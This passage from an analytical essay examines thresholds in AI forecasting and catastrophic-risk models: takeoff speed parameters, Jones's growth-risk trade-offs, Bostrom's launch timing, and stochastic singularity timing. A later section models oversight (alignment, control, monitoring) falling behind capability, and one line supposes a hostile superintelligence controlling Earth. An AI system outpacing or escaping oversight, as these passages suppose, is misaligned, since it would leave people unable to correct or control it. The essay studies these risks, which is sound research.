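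The forecast does depend on the present speed-up, which METR is far from certain about. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate, and its estimate of AI's share in the acceleration was also tentative. Some of the other extrapolations use Anthropic's staff surveys and automation figures, so they depend on the same company. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, the case for 2027 is much weaker, whatever the value of x.

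The model can also estimate the effect of a delay. Anthropic has postponed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In December 2026 Lifland gave the project's estimate that a six-week delay of this kind pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and added that the project's model probably understates the effect a little. Research continues during the delay, so the company keeps finding improvements it can use when training starts. By contrast, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the project's model to study a wait before new models may help with research, which delays the feedback itself.

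An estimate like this compares two runs of the same model, so errors in the arrival date partly cancel out, but errors in how the model treats training and research do not. If improvements found during the delay turned out to be hard to add to a large training run, the delay could be much longer than three days.

### Earlier forecasts and their record

Before forecasters used time horizons, the most influential forecast was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors. Cotra used comparisons with natural processes to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI capable of transforming the economy. The estimates ranged from about 10^24 operations, based on the learning a human brain does in one lifetime, to about 10^41, based on the whole of evolution. Cotra then projected when someone could afford that much computation as chips became cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets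 grew. The median forecast was around 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved it to around 2040.

The calculation has no regime threshold because it does not include AI speeding up its own development. If affordable computation grows tenfold every three years, for example, a requirement ten times as large adds three years to the forecast, whatever the original requirement was. The seventeen orders of magnitude between a lifetime and evolution would then shift the forecast by 51 years. Without the threshold, a forecast is therefore still imprecise and depends more on the target, as in the AI 2027 model when x is zero.

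The corrections of 2025 pushed the AI Futures Project's dates back, and its 2026 updates brought them forward. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The August update shortened the forecasts slightly, and the November one did so much more. The main reason for the November change was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing now, which is little evidence of whether doubling times are getting shorter.

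Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, AI 2027, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had reached about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By August the project put it at 70 to 90 per cent. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift, the measure closest to the feedback loop, was at only 17 per cent of the predicted level. In November Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimate that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. AI's estimated contribution to research thus went from far behind the scenario to ahead of it in nine months, though part of that change could be due to uncertainty in the estimates.

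## Do conclusions about catastrophic risk flip at a threshold?

Many estimates of catastrophic risk have no threshold. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits one route to disaster into six premises. People will be able to build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals, and will have strong incentives to do so. Safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones. Some unsafe systems will seek power, they will gain enough of it to disempower humanity permanently, and this will be an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming that the earlier ones hold, and multiplies them:

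0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5 per cent by 2070

Halving any one factor halves the estimate. Small errors can compound, since raising each of the first five factors by 15 per cent would double the estimate, but there is no threshold at which it suddenly changes. The premises concern matters of fact that people can't yet measure and have to judge.

Thresholds appear in models of a different sort, which ask what society should do about a risk or whether humanity can survive indefinitely.

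### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises the growth of consumption to 10 per cent a year but has a fixed yearly chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it. Another year is worthwhile as long as

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk

A typical American values a year of life at about $250,000 and consumes about $40,000 a year, so the left side is about 6. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the right side is 10. Society should therefore use the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

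How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, θ (theta, or γ in Jones's paper), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. If θ is 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If θ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so even infinitely many doublings add only a finite amount. The table uses a yearly risk of 1 per cent. The rows for θ = 1.1 and θ = 1.5 were calculated with Jones's formula, because these values fall between the published ones.

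| θ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1.1 | 22 | 9.3-fold | 20% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.3-fold | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the right side of the condition is only 5, and society should not use the AI at all, whatever θ is. The change from 40 years of use to none is gradual. With logarithmic utility, the best period of use is 6.7 years at a yearly risk of 1.5 per cent and reaches zero at 1.67 per cent. Jones calls both of his risk figures "completely made up", so we cannot tell from the model whether the real risk is above or below 1.67 per cent.

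The model also assumes that consumption stays constant without AI. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the paper by allowing for growth without AI, which weakens the case for taking a large risk.

### Infinite growth and longer lives

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year and replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk. The table shows the largest chance of extinction that society should accept.

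| θ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Utility has an upper limit when θ is above 1, so infinite consumption is only slightly better than fast growth. When θ is 1 or less, there is no limit, and society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. The regime does change at 1, but the accepted risk rises smoothly towards 100 per cent as θ falls towards 1. Jones's formula gives 17 per cent at a θ of 1.5 and 57 per cent at 1.1. The threshold is at 1 only if consumption becomes infinite. If consumption instead grows by 10 per cent a year forever, the same formula gives a threshold of 0.8.

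Researchers can estimate θ to some extent. In the model, a 1 per cent rise in consumption raises the dollar value of a year of life by (θ + 1/6) per cent at today's American incomes. Studies of how spending on safety rises with income could therefore help, but they provide little evidence about people 55 times as rich. Jones notes that most economists focus on values above 1, and finds the near-total tolerance of risk at lower values "unappealing". That reaction is partly an ethical judgement, as is the model's assumption that a 10 per cent chance of everyone dying is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population.

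Longer lives matter more than extra wealth when θ is 2 or 3. The right-hand column assumes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent. Extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does, so they can outweigh a much larger chance of extinction than extra wealth can.

Longer lives also reverse the effect of caring more about the future. With infinite consumption and a θ of 2, Jones lowers the discount rate, net of births, from 1 per cent to −0.45 per cent. If lives stay the same length, the accepted risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If lives double in length, the accepted risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent. It would reach 100 per cent at a discount rate of −0.5 per cent, because the long-lived future would then have infinite value. The deciding parameter is how much weight to give future people, an ethical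 question without an agreed answer.

### Paying for safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In the central case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's entire GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best spending level is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year. If the initial risk is 0.5 per cent instead, the best level falls to 8.3 per cent.

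Solving Jones's equation with the central values gives a cut-off at an initial risk of about 0.24 per cent, below which the best amount to spend on reducing risk is zero. Above that, the best amount rises gradually and is still under 3 per cent of GDP at a risk of 0.3 per cent. The effectiveness of spending also has a cut-off. At a risk of 1 per cent, it is best to spend nothing if spending a year's output would remove less than about 15 per cent of the removable risk.

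Both parameters are empirical. In a survey that Jones cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were 5 or 10 per cent, well above the cut-off, but nobody has measured how effective the spending would be. These figures give no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

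### Can humanity survive indefinitely?

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Suppose it starts at 10 per cent a century and falls as 0.1/t^a, where t counts centuries from t = 1. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−H), where H is the hazard added up over all future time. If a is above 1, H is 0.1/(a − 1), and humanity has some chance of lasting forever. If a is 1 or less, H is infinite and catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Whether software growth reaches a singularity likewise depends on whether an integral is finite.

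| a | Survival to t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | t = 1 million | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 77% | 56% | 37% | 5% | 0 |
| 1 | 79% | 63% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| 1.1 | 81% | 69% | 61% | 47% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 87% | 84% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

The threshold at a = 1 separates certain extinction from possible permanent survival, but at t = 10, nine centuries from the start, the rows for a = 0.9 and a = 1.1 differ by only four percentage points. Nobody could learn from past records how the hazard will fall over millions of years, so estimating a requires a theory of why risk would fall.

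Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, offers one. In this model the hazard rises with the amount of consumption goods that the economy produces and falls with the amount of safety it produces:

hazard = constant × consumption^ε ÷ safety^κ

As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they move workers and research into safety. The hazard may rise at first, but if society allocates its resources well, the hazard eventually falls exponentially, more than fast enough for H to be finite. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. Faster growth then increases risk in the short run but brings the safe period closer.

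The result has its own threshold, since Aschenbrenner finds that no policy may be able to prevent an eventual catastrophe if ε (epsilon) is large compared with κ (kappa) and safety research soon runs into diminishing returns. According to a comment on the online discussion *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the most important assumption is that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast enough.

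The philosopher David Thorstad also objects in *High risk, low reward* that the worst risks, such as AI and engineered diseases, come from technology and not from the amount people consume. He adds that safety research can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct one towards it, and that countries have little reason to pay for safety that benefits everyone. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that fear of rivals can lead countries to fund dangerous technology however rich they are.

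### Does faster progress reduce the total risk?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later versions of the paper partly answer these objections by tying risk to technology. If the danger at each level of technology depends on what already exists, moving through that level in half the time halves the exposure. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) concludes that acceleration typically raises total risk only if policy fails badly enough or acceleration itself creates enough danger.

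Acceleration might create danger if, for example, researchers tried out new technologies faster than they could check them. Suppose this part of the hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power z. Faster progress also shortens the time spent at each level of technology, so the risk per level is proportional to speed^(z − 1). This risk rises with speed if z is above 1 and falls if z is below 1. In their newest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) likewise state that faster growth raises this kind of risk if the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation.

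In an invented example with z at 2, each level of technology carries a 4 per cent risk from existing dangers and a 1 per cent risk from new experiments at today's pace. Doubling the pace changes these to 2 and 2 per cent, which lowers the total from 5 to 4. Doubling it again changes them to 1 and 4 per cent, which brings the total back to 5. The safest pace is therefore twice today's. If the two starting figures were swapped, it would be half of today's. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high", provided that some dangerous technology already exists.

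Whether the world should speed up or slow down therefore depends on the sizes of the two risks and on z. All three are empirical quantities, but nobody can measure them reliably, and z probably differs between technologies.

### The value of a safer century

Thorstad's main argument is about the value of reducing existential risk today. If every century of human life has the same value and the same risk of extinction, cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent of its current level is worth a tenth of one century's value, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. When risk is high, saving humanity now mostly exposes it to the same danger again in the next century.

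The action is worth much more only if the danger ends soon. The table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of the same 10 per cent cut if the risk is 20 per cent a century during a "time of perils" and much lower afterwards.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
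| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The action's value depends steeply on the later risk, but there is no threshold. When the perilous period is short, making the later risk ten times smaller makes the action about ten times as valuable. Humanity can also have a very long future even if the hazard falls too slowly for permanent survival. In the earlier example where a is 0.9, extinction is certain, but humanity lasts about ten million centuries on average.

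A threshold does appear if the value of each century grows by a constant percentage. With risk at 20 per cent a century, the value of the future becomes infinite once value grows by 25 per cent a century, or only about 0.22 per cent a year. Thorstad considers such growth implausible over the long run. If income per person kept growing at 2.1 per cent a year, it would exceed 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

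Thorstad doubts that risk will fall soon enough. Settling other planets would protect people from natural dangers such as asteroids, but these make up little of the total risk, and a hostile superintelligence that controlled Earth could probably reach Mars. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) disputes the argument about space but accepts that dealing with risks one at a time would not be enough. Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that AI could end the perils by managing other risks, which is a serious gap in an argument about AI.

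The later risk is empirical, but nobody can observe it for centuries, and how much future lives count is an ethical question. Policymakers don't need to settle either issue before acting, because the estimates above of worthwhile safety spending are based only on people alive today.

### When more investment starts to help the defender

Catastrophic risk also depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from better technology. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that which side gains more can change as both invest more.

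One of their models concerns software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose that a program has 10 flaws and that each side finds x of them at random. The attacker can then expect to have this many usable flaws:

x × (1 − x/10)

If the attacker and defender each find one of the ten flaws, the attacker has on average 0.9 flaws that the defender missed. That average rises to 2.5 when each side finds five, then falls to 0.9 at nine and zero at ten. More effort on both sides helps the attacker until the defender has found half of the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

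Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. When armies are small, an attacker can break through by concentrating its troops on a gap in the line. As armies grow, these breakthroughs initially get bigger, but eventually the defender has enough troops to cover the whole front.

Researchers could estimate the turning point in the software model from data. If two teams search for flaws independently, the share of one team's discoveries that the other has also made indicates what fraction of all the flaws the other has found. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite evidence from before 2019 that such overlaps were rare, which would put software on the side where more effort helps attackers. But if both sides use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which favours defenders and makes the overlap a misleading guide to how many flaws remain. Developers also keep adding new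 flaws, so defenders have to find them faster than they appear.

Historical evidence does little to locate the turning point. Tabarrok (2023) argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that past technologies seldom shifted the balance. O'Keefe agrees in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that the lack of a long-run trend in deaths from conflict is interesting, but replies that deaths do not measure the balance.

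### When to launch superintelligence

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to their lives, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

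Waiting can be even better if researchers are making AI safer. The table shows the best delay in Bostrom's model when the risk starts at 50 per cent.

| Yearly fall in the risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3% discount rate, life twice as good afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | never launch | launch now |
| 0.1% | launch now | 142 years | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | 29 years | launch now |
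| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |

In the top row, the best choice flips directly from launching now to never launching once the initial risk passes a threshold. Under Bostrom's assumptions, that threshold is 97 per cent without discounting, 44 per cent with a discount rate of 3 per cent, and 72 per cent with the same discount rate if life would also be twice as good. The discount rate and the quality of future life are largely matters of preference, on which people reasonably differ. They hardly matter in the bottom row, where the risk falls so fast that waiting three or four years is best in every column.

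The speed of safety progress is therefore often the parameter to measure. Without discounting, waiting becomes worthwhile once the risk falls by more than about 2 per cent a year if it starts at 50 per cent, 9 per cent if it starts at 20 per cent, and 37 per cent if it starts at 5 per cent. Above these thresholds, the best delay grows smoothly from zero. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly, so he often favours building it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years. Nobody has measured that burst of progress, and if it did not happen, there would be less reason to build the system quickly.

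The choice to count only existing people matters even more. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the acceleration that Bostrom's paper supports "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom leaves future generations to later work and cites his 2003 paper, which showed that very long delays can be best for them if waiting lowers the risk. Even people alive today care about more than their own lifespans. In the comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom accepts that wanting happy lives for one's children favours a longer wait, while wanting them for one's parents favours a shorter one.

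## What can a forecast say when the estimate straddles the threshold?

A forecaster who doesn't know whether r is above 1 can still give the odds that it is. Those odds depend both on the evidence and on how the forecaster chooses to spread probability over the values that the evidence allows.

### One range, three sets of odds

Forethought's simulation draws r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and Houlden treat equal ratios as equally likely, so r has the same chance of lying between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. This log-uniform distribution puts ln(3.6)/ln(9), or 58 per cent, of the probability above 1. A uniform distribution over the same range, where equal differences are equally likely, would put 2.6/3.2, or 81 per cent, above 1 without any new evidence.

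A forecaster could also start from 1/r, the number of times research input must double for software to double once. This is a reasonable choice, because the simulation's formula for doubling times uses 1/r. If 1/r is uniformly distributed, the chance that r is above 1 is only 33 per cent.

The right-hand column below shows what happens if a new study then measures r at 1.2 with a standard error of 20 per cent, about as precise as the chess estimate.

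| Quantity with a uniform distribution | Median r | Chance that r is above 1 | Chance after the new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 2.0 | 81% | 87% |
| logarithm of r | 1.2 | 58% | 82% |
| 1/r | 0.72 | 33% | 76% |

One good study would shrink the disagreement from 48 percentage points to 11. Until then, the shape of the prior matters at least as much as some disputes about the evidence. For example, changing the allowance for gains in capability in Davidson's adjustments moves the median r from 1.2 to 1.0 or 1.5. With a log-uniform distribution of the same relative width, those medians give a 50 or 68 per cent probability that r exceeds 1.

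The log-uniform distribution has the advantage of giving the same odds whether one works with r or 1/r. Davidson and Houlden instead draw r and λ at random and let them determine β. They argue that the best evidence concerns r, so if λ turns out to be high, β must be high too. They expect errors in the parameter values to matter much more than the sampling procedure. That may well be true of their main result, which depends mostly on the initial speed-up, but the chance that r is above 1 depends heavily on the prior and so, like a Sobol index, partly reflects the modeller's choice of range.

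### Averages that describe neither regime

In the five-year example with β at 1, software becomes 700 times as efficient if r is 0.9 and 160 billion times as efficient if r is 1.1. If the two values are equally likely, the mean outcome is 80 billion, while the outcome at the mean value of r is 10,300. Both figures are far above the lower outcome, and 10,300 is also far below the higher one.

The mean also doesn't show how likely each value is. Even if the chance of the higher value falls from 50 to 5 per cent, the mean is still as high as 8 billion. But the median is too sensitive to the odds, because it jumps from a value of 700 to one of 160 billion as that chance passes 50 per cent.

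Over one year this hardly matters, because the two outcomes are so close that their mean, 6.6, is a reasonable summary of both.

A single central scenario has the same weakness over long periods. Forethought plots runs with r starting at 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4. Progress slows from the start in the lowest run, speeds up for only a sixth of the way to the ceiling in the central run, and speeds up for 58 per cent of the way in the highest. Someone shown only the central run might conclude that a modest acceleration was the most likely outcome, although much of the probability lies in runs that look quite different.

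### A singularity with a random date

Even someone who knew r exactly could not give an exact date if discoveries arrive at random. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the smooth growth law with separate discoveries that each multiply A. Discoveries arrive at an average rate proportional to A^(λ − β), so when λ is larger than β, each discovery shortens the expected wait for the next.

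The threshold stays at r = 1 whether the discoveries are large, small or mixed, provided that their sizes are independent draws from one distribution. Infinitely many discoveries are certain to fit into a finite time if r is above 1, and never do otherwise.

The size of the discoveries does affect how predictable the date is. The next table uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, as in the earlier calculation where the pace of progress rises tenfold in 17 months.

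| Effect of each discovery on A | Mean time to singularity | 90% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 | almost zero |
| 10% rise | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| tenfold rise | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

A single slow discovery near the start can delay everything when there are only a few large discoveries to make, whereas with many small ones, the short and long waits cancel out.

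The relative uncertainty about the time left stays the same as the singularity approaches. If each discovery doubles A, the time left always averages about 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90 per cent range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. A government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time must therefore start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In this example the expected doubling time is 4.5 months at the outset, so the government would already be too late.

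### An infinite average wait

In the smooth growth law, the wait for the singularity is inversely proportional to λ − β, so it grows without limit as r falls towards 1. If we cannot rule out values of r just above 1, the chance of waiting longer than t eventually falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for the expected wait to be finite. Li and colleagues prove that the expected wait is infinite even if we assume that r is above 1, which makes the singularity certain to happen.

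Li and colleagues illustrate this with the 90 per cent interval for r in computer vision, 0.73 to 2.09. They fit a log-normal distribution (a bell curve for the logarithm of r) to the interval, which gives a 74 per cent chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten. They stress that this calculation checks their mathematics under a chosen prior, and is neither a forecast nor evidence for the prior.

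The infinite average comes from extremely long waits. In the illustration, the chance of waiting longer than t months is about 8.7/t for large t. Counting every wait of more than ten years as exactly ten years makes the average finite. Raising that cap to a hundred years adds about 20 months to the average, and raising it to a thousand years adds another 20.

The infinity also disappears if the forecast is about reaching a finite level of ability. When r is above 1 and software initially doubles every 4.5 months, a thousandfold improvement takes at most 45 months in the smooth model, however close r is to the threshold. A forecaster can therefore give a sensible average arrival time for a particular capability, but not for the singularity.

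### Could an observer tell in time?

Waiting for more evidence would be a good strategy if acceleration became obvious early. Li and colleagues test whether it does by giving an observer a record of every discovery and its date. The observer must decide whether discoveries are arriving at a steady average rate, as when r is 1, or at a rate that rises with each one. They ask how many discoveries the observer needs to see to keep the chance of error at 5 per cent in either case.

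Let ℓ be the amount that each discovery adds to the natural logarithm of the arrival rate, which is λ − β times the logarithm of the factor by which A rises. When ℓ is small, the number needed is about

n ≈ 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

The evidence builds slowly at first, because early waiting times look almost the same in both cases. After n discoveries, its strength is roughly proportional to ℓ² × n³, so detecting an acceleration one eighth as strong takes four times as many discoveries.

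If each discovery doubles A and λ − β is 0.39, then ℓ is 0.39 × ln 2, or 0.27. The approximate formula gives 7.6 discoveries, but the exact minimum is nine, since the chance of error is still 6.4 per cent after eight. Nine discoveries take 17.3 months on average. By then software is 512 times as efficient as at the start, and the singularity is on average only 1.7 months away.

| Effect of each discovery on A | Discoveries needed | Mean time until the decision | Mean time left | 90% range of time left |
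|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4–10.8 |
| 10% rise | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4–6.9 |
| doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.85–2.8 |
| tenfold rise | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 0.1–0.6 |

Small discoveries give far more warning. When each adds 1 per cent, the observer can decide after software has improved only 3.6-fold.

When r is nearer the threshold, detection takes longer, but there is also more time before the singularity. With λ at 1.06, so that r is 1.05, and discoveries of 1 per cent, the formula gives about 510 discoveries, which would take 2.4 years to collect. The singularity would still be more than eight years away. Not knowing which side of the threshold r is on is therefore least dangerous when r is very close to it, at least if the feedback loop is the only source of danger.

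All these figures are optimistic because they assume the observer knows the initial rate and exactly how strong the acceleration would be if it existed. Li and colleagues suspect that not knowing the initial rate would raise the number of discoveries needed by about 59 per cent, though they have not proved it. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of discoveries is enough. The figures also assume that acceleration begins with the first recorded discovery and that the observer decides only once. Someone who repeated the test after every discovery would raise more false alarms.

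Real observers also have to infer discoveries from papers, experiments and new models, some of which later turn out to be mistaken. OpenAI reported that its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday by mid-August 2026, but that figure measures activity, not how much the agents contributed to progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says that existing data, mostly from capability benchmarks, may not reflect real-world automation. The warning would probably come later in practice than in the table.

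### Delays, diverted effort and oversight

Li and colleagues also change the growth law in three ways. One adds a fixed delay before an improvement starts to help research. This rules out a singularity, as fixed-length rounds do in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. With r at 1.39 and a three-month delay, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

Developers could also divert AI researchers from capabilities research to safety or other uses. Diverting a constant share only delays the singularity. If λ is 1.40, diverting half the workforce makes it take 2.6 times as long to arrive. To prevent it, developers have to divert a larger share as capability grows. If r is 1.39, they need to divert at least 47 per cent of the workforce when A has grown tenfold, and 85 per cent when it has grown a thousandfold, to keep growth exponential. If r is 2.09, the top of the interval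 for computer vision, the minimum shares are 70 and 97 per cent. A developer that planned for the lower value could therefore divert most of its workforce and still not prevent the acceleration.

Oversight can fall behind capability even if a singularity is prevented. In the third extension, the diverted researchers improve oversight, meaning the ability to align, control and monitor AI. Oversight has its own λ and β. If the share of researchers stays constant, the ratio of oversight to capability tends to zero when λ − β is smaller for oversight than for capability, and grows without limit when it is larger. The share affects the long-run ratio only if λ − β is exactly the same for both.

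Spending a larger share on safety still delays the singularity and can greatly improve oversight before then, the only period in which the model could describe reality. Li and colleagues recommend measuring the returns to oversight research as well as its budget. They also give an example in which capability grows only exponentially and the share devoted to oversight approaches 100 per cent, yet oversight keeps falling further behind.

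### How climate scientists narrowed a similar range

Climate scientists have long faced a similar problem with climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Without feedbacks it would be about 1.2°C. But warming changes clouds, ice and water vapour in ways that cause further warming. If f is the fraction of the total warming that these feedbacks account for, the total is

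warming = 1.2°C / (1 − f)

With f at 0.65, warming is 3.4°C. Lowering f by 0.13 reduces it to 2.5°C, but raising f by 0.13 increases it to 5.5°C. Symmetric uncertainty about f thus produces a long tail of very high warming, as Roe and Baker (2007) explained in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* They argued that better knowledge of individual feedbacks would do little to narrow the range.

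The same formula applies to software below its threshold. If AI does all the research and computing power grows steadily, research input grows at the sum of the growth rates of computing and software. In the long run, software then grows r/(1 − r) times as fast as computing, which is four times as fast if r is 0.8 and nine times as fast if r is 0.9.

Critics objected that the bell curve for f gave some probability to values above 1, which would mean runaway warming. Roe and Armour (2011), in *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, replied that no realistic change to their assumptions would remove the long tail. In their central case, the upper half of the 90 per cent range is four times as wide as the lower half, and it would still be twice as wide if the uncertainty in f were halved. They expected progress to come from combining different kinds of estimate, or from comparing models with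 observations in more detail than global averages allow.

In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for climate sensitivity, the same range that a report had proposed in 1979. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) combined studies of feedback processes, the warming since industrialisation, and climates of the distant past. Low values were hard to reconcile with any of the three, and how much the Earth cooled in the last ice age was strong evidence against values above 4.5°C. The paper's 66 per cent range was 2.6 to 3.9°C, less than half as wide as the old one. In 2021 the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements* gave a best estimate of 3°C and a narrower range than before.

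Sherwood and Forest (2024) note in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?* that switching between two priors still moved one limit of the climate sensitivity range as much as leaving out a whole line of evidence. They think later studies claiming even narrower ranges neglected uncertainty about the models' structure. Lewis (2025), whose work they criticize, disputes this in *Comment on “Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?”*.

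AI forecasters cannot easily repeat this success. Estimates of r mostly compare the same kinds of data on software progress and research staff, so an error in the method could affect them all. Chess and computer vision may each have their own r, so estimates from the two fields may not measure the same quantity. Climate scientists can study the last ice age, but AI forecasters have no past episode in which AI did all the research. The value of r may also change as AI takes over research, whereas climate sensitivity is stable enough that evidence from different periods can help estimate it.

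The thresholds differ too. Roe and Baker treat an f of 1 or more as physically impossible, while in AI research values of r on both sides of the threshold are plausible. The extreme outcomes also arrive at different speeds. Roe and Armour point out that very high warming would take the longest to develop, perhaps thousands of years. In the growth law, a higher r brings the singularity sooner, so the most extreme outcomes would leave the least time to respond.

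## How should modellers report that a conclusion depends on a threshold?

Papers on AI progress usually disclose that r might be above or below 1, but a hurried reader can easily miss it. Chan and colleagues, writing for policymakers, explain in their main text what happens when r is below 1, equal to it and above it. They give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 there and describe the uncertainty as substantial, but they put the 90 per cent intervals, two of which include 1, in an endnote. Someone who skips the endnotes therefore learns that r is uncertain, but not that it could be below 1. One more sentence in the main text would have been enough to make this clear.

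Tadepalli acknowledges the problem in the paper's abstract, describing efficiency progress as "on the knife-edge", and then reports how often each condition for an explosion held. Both held in 49 per cent of the simulated draws, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent and neither in 7 per cent, so readers can see that the efficiency condition fails more often.

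Tadepalli also gives two central values for the smaller of the two returns. It is 1.07 with every input at its central estimate, but the median across the draws is 0.99. The two values come from the same data but fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and Tadepalli says the difference means nothing. Reporting only one of them would have made the result seem more certain than the evidence supports.

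Other modellers include both outcomes as branches of the model. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, an intelligence explosion makes the economy double in less and less time. Without one, the economy settles into a new, steady exponential growth rate. Past transitions suggest it might then double every few days or weeks. A table shows that Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano expect the explosion, while the economist Robin Hanson does not. Hanson still expects the economy to double within weeks or months, so growth would be much faster than today's even without an explosion.

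### The dispute over Davidson and Houlden's paper

Davidson and Houlden's paper on the size of a software intelligence explosion drew a sharper complaint from a reader who had gone through it twice. The reader objected online that the paper was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of the inputs justified. The main example was the ceiling on software, for which Davidson and Houlden had allowed a 3- to 30-fold gain from fundamental improvements to the way the brain learns. The reader asked why the figure could not be 300, or three million, since the known laws of physics barely constrain it. The reader also feared that people without hours to spend on the paper would mistake its formal modelling for evidence.

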